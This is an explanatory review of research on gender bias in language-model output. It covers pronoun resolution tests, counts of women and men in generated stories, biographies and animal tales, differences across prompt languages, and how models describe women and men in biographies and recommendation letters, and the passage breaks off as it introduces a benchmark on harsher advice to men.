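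Decoding, as this last step is called, can also reverse a preference. Stories often settle a character's gender with a name. Suppose a model naming an engineer gives 3% to each of twenty men's names and 10% to each of four women's names. Men's names total 60%, so under ordinary sampling most engineers are men. But the four most likely names are all women's, so if the software always picks the most likely name, every engineer is a woman. At a temperature of 0.5, about 69% of the engineers are women. A finding that a chatbot writes mostly about women, or mostly about men, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the decoding settings.

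### Pronouns in the chatbots of 2023

In an early test of these associations in chatbots, *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) gave four models sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. Either person could be "she". Each of the 15 basic sentences had four versions, covering both orders of the two occupations and both pronouns. Comparing the answers across versions could distinguish a model that matched pronouns to stereotypes from one that followed grammar or assumed that nurses run late.

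When the pronoun was ambiguous, the models' answers followed gender stereotypes. With "she", the models were on average 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation, and with "he" they were 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one. They mentioned the ambiguity only 5% of the time. When the sentence made the person's gender clear, as in "Mary, the doctor" and "John, the nurse", they matched the pronoun to the right person at least 97% of the time.

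Kotek and colleagues also report that the models' answers tracked people's beliefs about occupations more closely than they tracked employment figures. For "he" the difference was fairly clear, with rank correlations of 0.67 for beliefs and 0.50 for employment figures. For "she" it was slight, at 0.49 and 0.46. They had picked the occupations using ratings of people's beliefs, which may have favored beliefs in the comparison. They attribute the result to models learning from what people write, and say that relatively affluent white men from North America write a disproportionate share of it.

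The models' explanations were unreliable when the researchers asked follow-up questions, so asking a chatbot why it made the engineer a man is unlikely to reveal much. In a sentence about a professor and a teaching assistant, one explanation was that "he" meant the professor because "professor" was the closest noun. When the same sentence used "she", the explanation was that "teaching assistant" was the closest noun.

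This has since changed, at least in stories. Chen and colleagues found that all ten models they tested wrote too few men by either of the study's baselines. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, while men did so in only five. The study also ranked the occupations by the share of men among the main characters. In all ten models, this ranking matched people's ratings of the occupations better than it matched employment, though the two were close for GPT-4o (0.57 and 0.54).

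These two findings are compatible. If the share of men fell from 90% to 50% among engineers, from 50% to 20% among teachers, and from 10% to 2% among nurses, women's share would rise in every job, but the jobs would keep the same order from most to least male. An engineer in a recent model's story may well be a woman, and engineering may still be among the most male jobs the model writes about. But Chen and colleagues used stories, while Kotek and colleagues used pronouns, so some of the apparent change may come from the task.

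### What post-training can change

Post-training is the most obvious candidate for what happened between the training text and the output. If the people who rank a model's answers prefer stories with women in professional jobs, training on those rankings makes the model more likely to write about a woman engineer. If they prefer answers that avoid assumptions, the model may write "they" or repeat "the engineer". They may also reward a refusal when a user asks whether men make better engineers, but training the model to refuse may leave the underlying association unchanged.

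The example answers that developers use at this stage can also affect gender associations. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports that women's nouns and pronouns outnumber men's in Dolci-Instruct-SFT, a public set of instructions and model answers. This might make a model more likely to write about women. But the count includes words like "mother" and "queen", so it doesn't show how many of the engineers mentioned in the dataset are women.

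In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI studied six of its own models across millions of interactions and 66 kinds of task, looking for harmful stereotypes in how the answers varied with the user's gender or race. It reports that reinforcement learning during post-training, which rewards preferred answers, significantly reduced these biases. As the developer, OpenAI can examine its models at stages that outsiders never see. However, the study concerns how a chatbot treats the person using it. A model could treat male and female users alike and still give both of them stories about male engineers.

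Hafner, in *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, calls the fixes to models' gender stereotypes "surface-level". She recalls that early models answered the question "What is a woman?" with misogynistic stereotypes, whereas recent ones decline to answer. She and two colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute tested 16 models and found that all tied gender closely to biological sex. Mistral and Llama models were often less likely to complete a sentence about a person with "nonbinary" than with a random word such as "windshield". The experiments show associations that polite answers would hide, but they are weaker evidence about what post-training did, partly because the 16 models include versions of GPT-2, which dates from before this kind of post-training was common.

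### When the answer depends on the task

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case that language models contain hidden stereotypes. The researchers, who work at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, gave seven models seven kinds of task covering nine types of bias, including gender, race and caste. Their stereotype score is the share of answered prompts on which the model made the stereotyped choice, so refusals don't count. A score of 0.5 means no overall preference. These are the scores of three of the models on six of the tasks, pooled across all nine types of bias.

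| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Grok-4.1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two people | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pick the more plausible sentence | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Complete a sentence | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Fill in a blank | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Continue a story | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Assign two people to roles | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.96 |

The same model can look heavily stereotyped or strongly counter-stereotyped depending on the task. Testing Claude Haiku 4.5 only on plausible sentences would lead to the opposite conclusion from testing it only on fill-in-the-blank items. This difference between tasks is well supported, and it is a good reason to distrust any single test.

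Kumar and colleagues argue that post-training teaches models to resist stereotypes when a question is obviously a test of bias (as in the first two tasks), and that the stereotypes return when it isn't. Their scores don't fully support this. In four of the seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, the average score was higher on the obvious tests than on the subtle ones. Models refused some of the obvious questions, but when they answered a direct choice between two people, they nearly always gave the stereotyped answer.

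Some of the tasks also encourage stereotyped answers. In the fill-in-the-blank task, the model is told to choose the most logical group from a list. In the role task, it is told to assign roles "based on common societal perceptions", so an answer that makes the man an engineer may correctly reflect what many people believe.

The average score for gender across all tasks was 0.65, with models ranging from 0.46 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.82 for the two versions of Grok-4.1. The gender category includes trans and non-binary people, so the score doesn't compare only women and men. In the fill-in-the-blank task, models refused 3.7% of the gender prompts with a negative description and 0.3% of those with a positive one. Both rates are low, but the gap suggests that models are less likely to refuse flattering stereotypes, such as the idea that women are naturally nurturing, than insults.

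Kumar and colleagues infer the effect of post-training by comparing different companies' models, not by testing any model before and after it. They point out that Grok-4.1 seldom refused and had high scores on most tasks. But the models also differ in their training text and design. The scores show that the pattern varies by task, and "redirected" is a reasonable guess about how it arose.

### What outsiders can know about closed models

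Most explanations of why recent chatbots write about so many women have the same gap. Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that developers tried to correct an old imbalance and overdid it. As evidence, they compare GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model whose stories had male main characters 82% of the time. But GPT-2 XL is also much smaller and was trained on different text, and either difference could have contributed to the contrast.

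A convincing test would compare one model just before and just after post-training, using the same prompts and settings. Researchers can do this with open models such as OLMo, whose developers publish the training text and versions of the model from several stages of training. Companies with closed models usually release only the finished model, and rarely disclose whether they have deliberately changed how it portrays women and men.

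Kotek and colleagues note that a company's software could also have altered some of the answers they received, and that they had no way to find out. A chatbot may have hidden instructions from its developer about how to describe people. An outsider who asks for a thousand stories can find that 800 of the engineers are women, but not whether the training text, the post-training, an instruction or the temperature setting caused this. Anyone who wants to change the result needs to know the cause, because new training examples would be the wrong remedy for a skew that comes from always choosing the most likely answer.

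## Who is left out of generated text

When a prompt names a job or an animal but no gender, a language model must either choose one or avoid specifying it. Researchers can count these choices without knowing how a company trained the model. Early models tended to portray people in most jobs as men. Many later models portray doctors and engineers as women, but write almost no female animals and, in some languages, give most film and video roles to men.

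### Male defaults in GPT-2 and GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, and included an early test of gender bias across 388 occupations. The researchers gave the model openings such as "The engineer was a" and compared the probability that a man's word would come next with the probability of a woman's. The man's word was more likely for 83% of the occupations. With the opening "The competent engineer was a", most occupations leaned further towards men. "Incompetent" left the lean about the same as with no adjective, so the increase came with the praise rather than with adjectives in general.

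An occupation counts towards the 83% whether the man's word is slightly more probable or overwhelmingly so. An average score shows the size of the lean:

score = average over all occupations of log(probability of a woman's word ÷ probability of a man's word)

One test scores whether a language model is more likely to use words for men or words for women when describing people in different occupations. Zero means no lean, and a negative score means a lean towards men. GPT-3 scored −1.11, which means that a word for a man was about three times as probable as a word for a woman in a typical occupation. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) repeated the test on a model three times the size of GPT-3 and reported −0.77, or roughly two to one.

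Evidence on GPT-2, released in 2019, is less direct. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021) compared the jobs GPT-2 predicted with American employment figures and found that the model stereotyped women's jobs more than men's. But its prompts stated the person's gender, so they could not show whom the model leaves out when the prompt doesn't specify one. The closest evidence on that question comes from a later study in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-2 XL write stories, and 82% of the main characters were men.

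### Women doctors and hardly any male nurses

The male default had disappeared from many jobs by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. In *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, Spillner (2024) asked it for 27 stories about "a day in the life" of a person in each of 66 professions. People rate half of these professions as typically female and half as typically male, so a model that either copied the stereotypes or ignored gender would have produced roughly equal numbers of women and men. Spillner counted 1,171 women and 609 men. The other two characters, both computer programmers, were non-binary or had no stated gender.

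In the generated text, butchers and carpenters were still mostly men, and pilots, chefs and professors were split almost evenly by gender. But men made up no more than a fifth of the doctors, dentists, lawyers, astronauts and research scientists, although people rate all of these as male jobs. Of the 33 typically female professions, 28 had no men at all.

*LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) reports that four models from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B) behaved in much the same way. Men made up 0% to 5% of their nurses, receptionists, interior designers and cashiers, and mostly 95% to 100% of their butchers, farmers and firefighters. In most of the models, women also made up a far larger share of lawyers, chief executives and software engineers than in American employment figures. In Gemini 1.5 Pro's stories, men were 1% of software engineers, compared with 80% in employment,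 and 6% of chief executives, compared with 69%.

Chen and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025. Their prompt gave the main character's job and asked for the opening of a story, "including the full name of the main character". Each model responded 75 times for each of 106 occupations. Women typically made up between 65% and more than 80% of the main characters. In every model, men made up less than a fifth of the main characters in the median occupation. Men's share of characters was lower than their share of employment by an average of 14 percentage points in the smallest model of Google's Gemma 2 family, the smallest gap, and 29 points in Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, the largest. Women also outnumber men in the model-written biographies that Mickel and colleagues examined.

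Many of these models give all or most workers in an occupation the same gender. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, asked four models for more than a million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, including each worker's gender. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium gave every worker the same gender, while GPT-4 did so for 99% of workers and Gemini 2.5 for 89%.

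The gender the models chose for workers in an occupation usually matched the real majority, but in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation it did not. In 20 of those 27, a mostly male job became mostly female. All four models made most chefs women, although women are 23% of chefs employed in the United States. Gemini made 78% of engineers women, compared with 15% in employment. Truck drivers, construction workers and electricians were even more male in the generated text than in employment.

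Percentage-point gaps can hide the complete omission of a group. Women hold about 87% of American nursing jobs, so in stories with no male nurses, women exceed their employment share by only 13 points. Among Gemini's engineers, women exceed their employment share by 63 points, but 22% of the engineers are still men. A chart of these gaps would therefore make the omission of men look worse among engineers than among nurses.

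Whether models over-represent women overall is less clear, because van der Linden and colleagues' analyses gave conflicting results. In a plain average across occupations, women came out slightly above their employment share. A regression on all four models together put women 6.1 points below that share at the median occupation. Separate regressions for each model put women above it in three models and below it in Gemini, even though Gemini reversed more majorities than any other model. The results for particular jobs are easier to interpret than these overall figures.

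The total also depends on which jobs the researcher picks. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) counted 172 women in 360 stories by GPT-3.5, a slight male majority, although Spillner had found nearly two women for every man with the same model. The newer study used nine professions, with ten stories per profession for each of four countries, Canada, Germany, India and Bangladesh. Six of the ten civil engineers in the German stories were women, compared with none of the ten in the Indian stories. Ten stories are too few to draw firm conclusions about a country, but the difference suggests that the gender a model usually gives an engineer can vary with the user's location.

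### How women can gain everywhere while the stereotypes stay

The models in Chen and colleagues' study overrepresented women but still ranked the jobs by gender much as people's stereotypes do. An experiment on OLMo 3, an open model from late 2025, helps show how both can happen at once and how this affects men in jobs already seen as female. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* compares four versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, one from before post-training and one from after each of its three stages. Each version wrote 2,400 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not mention gender.

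The results are odds, meaning the number of women for every man. Compared with the model before post-training, the odds of a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Suppose the odds rise 3.14-fold in three jobs with different starting shares (invented for this example).

| Men before | Men after | Share of the men who disappear |
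|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 18% |
| 50% | 24% | 52% |
| 10% | 3% | 66% |

The order of the jobs does not change, but the mostly male job keeps most of its men, while the mostly female job loses two thirds of its few men. A general push towards women therefore has the least effect where women are scarcest and leaves almost no men in nursing. The calculation is a simplification, because the regression behind the 3.14 assumes the same multiplier for every occupation.

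The differences between jobs were far larger than the effect of post-training. Across the four versions, the odds that a secretary was a woman were about eight times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of those for an artist.

Comparing OLMo 3 before and after post-training, which closed models do not allow, only partly supports the theory that developers overcorrected a male bias. Before post-training, the model already overrepresented women relative to their share of employment in nearly all of the 84 occupations that the researchers screened. Post-training increased this lean towards women. The example answers used in the first stage of post-training do not explain the increase, since their nouns and pronouns for women outnumbered those for men by just 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations appeared more often with men.

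The evidence that each stage has a separate effect is weak, because the ranges of uncertainty around the three figures overlap heavily. The first increase may also be partly due to a difference in prompts. The earliest version had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the start of a first-person description to continue, while they gave the others a request.

### Talking animals

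Stories about animals give nearly the opposite result. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) chose them partly because they are common in children's reading, and partly because earlier research had found more gender bias in human writers' animal characters than in their human ones. They also suspected that developers had tuned their models' stories about people such as doctors and flight attendants but had not considered animals such as bears.

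Finkley and colleagues gave six language models, released in 2024 and 2025, a fragment of a story in which an animal announces where it must go, such as "I must go to the river." The model had to continue the story from the animal's arrival in up to three sentences. The prompts combined seven animals (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig and rabbit) with four destinations (farm, kitchen, river and store). The researchers ran each combination 50 times at each temperature setting, usually with three settings per model, and collected 23,800 stories.

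Software then identified the pronouns that referred to the animal and labelled the character masculine for "he", feminine for "she" and neutral for "it" or "they". Stories that used no pronoun and just repeated "the bear" got a separate label. The researchers compared these results with 1,327 people's answers to an almost identical exercise that Walsh had run with *The Pudding*, an online data journalism magazine.

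| Writer | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or no pronoun | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.9% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% | 10% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% | 1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% | 22% |
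| Average of the models | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% | 5% |

Only 513 of the 23,800 stories had a feminine animal, and cats accounted for more than half of those. There were 3,400 stories about each species, and 43 rabbits, 19 dogs and 8 bears were feminine. Mistral's model wrote nine feminine characters in 4,200 stories, and all nine were cats. Claude was the only model to write at least one feminine character for every species. Changing the sampling temperature or sending the animal to a kitchen instead of a farm made little difference.

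The true number may be a little lower than 513. When the researchers checked 200 stories by hand, they found that the software had identified every feminine character, but a fifth of the characters it had labelled feminine were not feminine.

### Does neutral wording erase female characters?

Finkley and colleagues argue that language models erase female characters from stories even though they often avoid gender. They suggest developers may have taught models to avoid gender when the prompt leaves it open, as a safe way to avoid bias. The models write "it" or "the pig" more than half the time, which looks fair, but nearly all the characters who do get a gender are male. Someone who reads a hundred of these stories will meet about 41 male characters and two female ones. As an alternative, Finkley and colleagues would prefer models to spread characters more equally across masculine, feminine,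 non-binary and ambiguous.

Walsh called the part about developers a hypothesis in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), and noted that outsiders can only probe the models, which are largely proprietary. Some of the neutral wording may also come from English speakers' habit of calling an animal "it". People wrote about birds without gender 64% of the time.

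Neutral wording such as "it" does not appear to be the main cause of the missing females, since it removes males too. OLMo 3, the most neutral of the six models, wrote 71% fewer masculine characters than the human respondents and 76% fewer feminine ones. It also has the second-highest share of feminine characters, while GPT-5.1, the least neutral model, has one of the lowest.

In the human respondents' stories, the animal always went to the river, so the fairest comparison uses only the models' river stories. In those, 31.6% of the animals were masculine and 2.8% feminine, both lower than the human figures. If the models had used neutral wording just as often but kept the human ratio of males to females, about 8.6% of the animals would have been feminine. By this estimate, neutral wording accounts for a little under half of the drop from 13.4% feminine animals in the human stories to 2.8%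 in the models', and a stronger preference for males accounts for the rest.

The evidence differs between species. In river stories about cats, the models avoided gender 89% of the time, compared with 53% for people. People made cats female more often than any other animal, so the models used neutral wording most where female characters were most likely to appear. This is good evidence for Finkley and colleagues' argument, but dogs are evidence against it. The models gave dogs a gender more often than people did, yet made only 19 of 3,400 female, compared with nearly 13% in the human answers. Neutral wording cannot explain this shortage of female dogs, because the models made dogs male by default.

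Neutral pronouns for an animal also do little to represent non-binary people. The word "it" does not suggest any human identity, and Finkley and colleagues remark that using it can make a character seem more like an object. The researchers found only two stories in which a model used "they" for a single character. ScienceAlert's *AI Models Practically Erase Female Characters From Kids Stories* reports that 3% of the human responses used "they", and quotes Finkley saying that the models erased "all non-masculine identities".

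How bad the models look depends on the baseline. The human comparison group was readers of *The Pudding* who answered an online survey for a chance to win merchandise. Of those who gave their gender, 578 were women and 413 were men. Children's authors, or parents making up bedtime stories, might have produced more or fewer female animals. The human answers were also unequal, with three males for every female. *The Pudding* also examined 300 popular children's books and found that most of the common species were usually male, though cats, ducks and birds leaned slightly female. On female characters, the models fall so far short of all these baselines that a better sample of people would probably not change the finding. A better sample could easily change the finding on males, because the models' overall average of 40.6% is almost the same as the human figure.

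### What models say when asked, and what they write

A model can describe fairly accurately whether men or women usually do a job, yet not reflect that pattern in the text it generates. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, first surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Respondents said who usually performs each of 22 roles in their country, on a five-point scale from almost always men to almost always women. The roles included 12 occupations and 10 domestic roles, such as shopping for groceries or playing with children.

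The researchers put the same question to eight models, including GPT-5.1 (late 2025), several smaller open models from 2024 and 2025, and three adapted for users in India, Kenya or Nigeria. They also asked the models for scripts and other media showing, for example, an Indian person working as a doctor, and recorded the main character's gender.

The direct answers matched the survey well, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. Across the 22 roles, those answers implied that men do 44% of the work. In the media the same models wrote, men had 66% of the roles. Cooks changed the most. The models' answers implied that 16% of cooks are men, but 79% of the cooks they wrote were. (The Yoruba prompts confused cooks with police officers, so that example needs some caution.)

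The exact size of the change is uncertain because the two tasks use different scales. Kazemi and colleagues had to assume that an answer of "most often men" means 75% men, and they counted a main character of unclear gender as half male and half female. They therefore use the percentages only to show the direction of the change. The change still appeared when they put both tasks on the same three-point scale.

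The language of the prompt mattered a great deal.

| Country and language | Men's share, direct answers | Men's share, generated media |
|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% |
| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% |

A team that tested its model only in English would have found an almost even split and missed what a Hindi-speaking user gets. In English, the change from direct answers to media was small and not statistically significant for India, Kenya or Nigeria. Grammatical gender does not seem to explain the difference between languages. Yoruba, which has no gendered pronouns, shows nearly as large a shift as Hindi, whose verbs and adjectives mark gender and default to the masculine. Hausa also has grammatical gender but shows hardly any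 shift.

Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the imbalance in the films and television they learned from, where men outnumber women by about three to one. One of the adapted models, UlizaLlama3, offers some support for this. Its developer trained it further on Swahili conversations that came largely from pregnant women and new mothers, and it was the only model to shift towards women, though the result was borderline. A Nigerian model built in a similar way from different text shifted towards men.

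However, seven of the 22 roles moved towards women in the media, including doctor, engineer and legislator, which the models had described as mostly male when asked directly. Some of the change therefore comes from the differences between roles shrinking, but that alone would not turn cooks from mostly women into mostly men.

Instructions meant to reduce the bias had mixed results. When Kazemi and colleagues told the models to include balanced representation across genders, or not to default to a male protagonist, seven of the eight models overshot towards women. For GPT-5.1, the correlation between the characters it wrote and the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the first instruction and to −0.09 with the second. The lower correlation is a failure only for someone who wants the characters to match the stereotypes in the survey rather than an equal split. A third instruction, to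 match the country's real demographics, brought no reliable improvement.

The survey is an imperfect standard of accuracy because it records what people recruited through Facebook advertisements believe about their country, and only 30 of them were American. The American answers still tracked employment statistics closely. The Indian answers did too for formal jobs such as teacher and engineer, but not for informal work, where official surveys tend to undercount women.

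### Workers without faces

Models that can read images also tend not to mention gender unless asked. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four small open models from 2024 and early 2025 on pictures of workers whose faces were hidden or missing, with 60 pictures for each of 15 jobs. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned a gender. When asked whether the person was male or female, the models usually answered male, even for jobs that women dominate. The four models called between 88% and 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. The models consistently called only makeup artists female, though three of the four also leaned that way for nurses.

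Another image generator made the pictures, and one person checked them for visible signs of gender. That person could have missed an outline or a pair of shoulders that looked slightly male. The test also provides little evidence about larger or newer models.

### Why the counts differ

Some of these results come from the same models, so differences between models cannot be the whole explanation. In Chen and colleagues' stories, GPT-4o gave men a share of roles 19 percentage points below their share of employment, yet it made only 2.8% of the animals in Finkley and colleagues' study female. OLMo 3 leaned towards women in most jobs, but wrote 11.5% of its animals as male and 3.2% as female. Both models seem to lean towards women when writing about people with jobs, but not when writing about animals. This could be because developers dealt with the cases that critics complained about, or because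 recent fiction about working people has more heroines than recent fiction about animals.

The form of the request also matters. A prompt that requires a full name almost forces the model to choose a gender, whereas a model writing a three-sentence continuation about a pig can use "the pig" throughout. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) analysed about 150,000 children's stories by five models and found less gender bias when the prompt gave the child a trait stereotyped as male or female than when it gave none. Prompts without any description, which researchers favour because they seem neutral, may therefore show models at their most biased.

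A handful of names may account for part of the pattern. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write 44,782 stories under various instructions. With no special instruction, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had a 7.3% chance of sharing a first name, and names such as Elara and Elias recurred. A name usually determines a character's gender, so a model that often uses the name Elara will write many women even if it has no general tendency to write about them. The paper cites a study by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one open model's tendency to write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A gender skew could likewise start with a few thousand examples that nobody chose with gender in mind. Mozo Quesada and colleagues did not count women and men,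 so this is untested. They did find that when they banned the most frequent names, the models concentrated on new ones, which suggests that a simple ban would be an unreliable way to fix a gender skew too.

Newer models are not reliably more balanced than older ones. Between GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-5.1 in late 2025, the share of male animals rose from 40% to 65%, mainly because the newer model gave more of its animals a gender. The share of female animals fell from 2.8% to 1.8%. The gender counts above include no models released after late 2025, so they do not cover the leading models of late 2026. Given how much changed between the two OpenAI models, the figures may not hold for their successors.

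## How women and men are described when they do appear

A model can write about equal numbers of women and men and still describe them differently. Suppose a user asks for 1,000 short biographies of surgeons, and 500 of the surgeons are women. This meets the equal-shares baseline. But if most of the women are described as compassionate mentors who overcame obstacles, and most of the men as gifted technicians, the biographies follow a stereotype. Raising the number of women would not fix this, because the added biographies would describe them the same way.

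### Biographies from three models

In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) examined who appears in generated text and how the text describes them. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B for biographies and personas (profiles of imaginary people) in 63 occupations. Some prompts named only the occupation, as in "Describe a surgeon as if you are writing a biography". Others also specified that the person was a woman, a man or non-binary.

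A program then assigned each text a gender by counting pronouns and titles such as "Ms." and "Mr." It labelled a text non-binary only if the text contained a term such as "non-binary" and neutral pronouns outnumbered the gendered ones. When the prompt specified a gender, the program identified it correctly more than 99.6% of the time. When the prompt left gender open, the program could not classify about 20% of GPT-3.5's texts and 2% of Llama's. It discarded any text it could not classify.

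In all three models, women outnumbered men on average, and in most occupations their share was higher than in the American workforce. GPT-4o-mini and Llama leaned towards women more than GPT-3.5 did, though plumbers and carpenters remained almost entirely men. GPT-3.5 and Llama generated no non-binary people when the prompt did not specify gender, and GPT-4o-mini generated none in 35 of the 63 occupations.

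To compare descriptions, Mickel and colleagues needed at least 100 texts about each gender for every occupation and prompt, so they dropped any occupation in which women or men made up less than 10% of the texts. This left fewer than 36 occupations. They excluded nursing for all three models because none produced any texts about male nurses. The results therefore can't show how models describe men in jobs where men almost never appear.

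### A score for the difference

For each occupation, the researchers looked for words that were distinctly more common in texts about one gender. The odds of a word are its count divided by the count of all other words, and the test compares the odds in the two sets of texts:

z = (log odds in women's texts − log odds in men's texts) ÷ standard error

A word counts as distinctive of the women's texts if its z-score is at least 1.96, and the reverse comparison finds the words distinctive of the men's. The calculation also includes word counts from general English, which helps keep words such as "the" off the lists.

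Mickel and colleagues then asked whether the words that mark women when the prompt leaves gender open resemble the words that mark women when the prompt asks for a woman. Using a word embedding, they took the distance between two words, *d*, as 1 minus their cosine. The Chamfer distance from one set of words, *C*, to another, *T*, matches each word in *C* with its nearest word in *T* and averages the distances:

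CH(*C*, *T*) = (1 ÷ number of words in *C*) × sum over each *c* in *C* of the smallest *d*(*c*, *t*) for any *t* in *T*

The Subset Representational Bias Score is the difference between two Chamfer distances. Here *W* is the set of words that mark women when the prompt asks for a woman, and *M* is the equivalent set for men:

score(*C*) = CH(*C*, *W*) − CH(*C*, *M*)

The score is negative when the words in *C* are closer to the women's set and positive when they are closer to the men's. The following example for engineers uses invented distances and two words in each set.

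| Word from prompts without gender | advocate (*W*) | awards (*W*) | startup (*M*) | gaming (*M*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inspire (marks women) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| diversity (marks women) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| software (marks men) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| cycling (marks men) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

For the words that mark women, the nearest words in *W* are 0.5 and 0.3 away, an average of 0.40. The nearest in *M* are 0.8 and 0.7 away, an average of 0.75. The score is 0.40 − 0.75 = −0.35. The same steps give the words that mark men a score of 0.80 − 0.50 = +0.30.

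In the real data, the words describing women scored lower than those describing men in every occupation and model that the researchers could compare. A user who asks for an engineer and happens to get a woman therefore gets a similar kind of description to a user who asks for a female engineer.

The score uses only words that already distinguish women from men, so it can't show how much of the text differs. Biographies that differ in ten words could score the same as biographies that differ in a thousand. The embedding may also exaggerate the gap, because it places words closer together when they share a gender association, such as "receptionist" and "softball".

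From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini, the words used to describe women moved closer to those from prompts that asked for women, and the words used to describe men moved closer to those from prompts that asked for men. Mickel and colleagues conclude that the newer model may have amplified the bias. The evidence is thin, because the p-values were 0.034 for women and 0.037 for men, and a standard correction for running two tests would require a value below 0.025. It is safer to conclude only that the descriptions of women and men did not become more alike as the number of women grew.

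### The words that set women and men apart

Mickel and colleagues sorted the marked words into 1,500 clusters of related meaning. They examined 30 clusters that were at least 50% more common for one gender and appeared in at least three occupations in every model. Most of these were more common for women, and they included clusters containing "empathy", "yoga", "passion", "inspire", "awards", "diversity" and "advocate". A cluster containing "sports" and "basketball" was more common for men.

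One cluster contained "woman" and "female", but no cluster contained the equivalent words for men. Linguists call this markedness: writers treat one group as the default and mention group membership mainly for everyone else. For example, a biography may say that a surgeon broke barriers as a woman, while a biography of a male surgeon may not comment on his gender.

Men get stereotypes too, as descriptions of individual occupations show. The words that mark Llama's male software engineers include "introverted", "beard" and "hoodies". The words for its female software engineers include "warm" and "empathetic", but also "assertive", "PhD" and "award". Both lists combine results from prompts that specify gender and prompts that don't. The descriptions therefore do not simply contrast agentic men with communal women.

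### Recommendation letters

That simpler contrast comes from an earlier study of recommendation letters, *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023). The study began by asking ChatGPT to write letters based only on a name, age, gender and occupation. ChatGPT described Kelly as a "well-liked member" of the academic community and Joseph as a "natural leader". Across 120 such letters, the odds of agentic words were 1.18 times as high for men as for women, while the odds of communal words were 0.91 times as high.

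In the main experiment, Wan and colleagues controlled for the candidate's record by changing the names and genders in Wikipedia biographies, so that the same career appeared once as a woman's and once as a man's. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 letters from these biographies, and Alpaca, a small open model, wrote 4,228. A classifier then labelled sentences as agentic or communal. In both models, men's letters had a larger share of agentic sentences. The pattern was less consistent for individual words, since ChatGPT's most distinctive adjectives for men included "humble", "generous" and "kind".

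The models also invented details that the biographies did not support. In the women's letters, the sentences containing these details were even less agentic than the letters as a whole. A user who checked a letter only against the candidate's record might therefore delete some of the gender difference without looking for it.

Later studies partly agree. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) found more agentic language about men than about women in model-written biographies, reviews of professors and recommendation letters. Human-written text showed the same pattern, but the largest gaps were in the models' text. *What's in a Name?* compared ChatGPT letters written for men's and women's names and also found differences, but their nature and direction depended on the prompt. The models in these studies are now old, so the results are better evidence of how the bias can arise than of what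 a current chatbot writes.

### Harsher answers to men

When users ask for advice about their own bad behaviour, men are the ones at a disadvantage. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMA-Bench, a test built from 1,298 conflicts in which the person writing to the model is in the wrong. Language models first drafted each conflict without mentioning gender, other models checked the drafts for hidden clues to gender, and experts screened the results. Each conflict was then given two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

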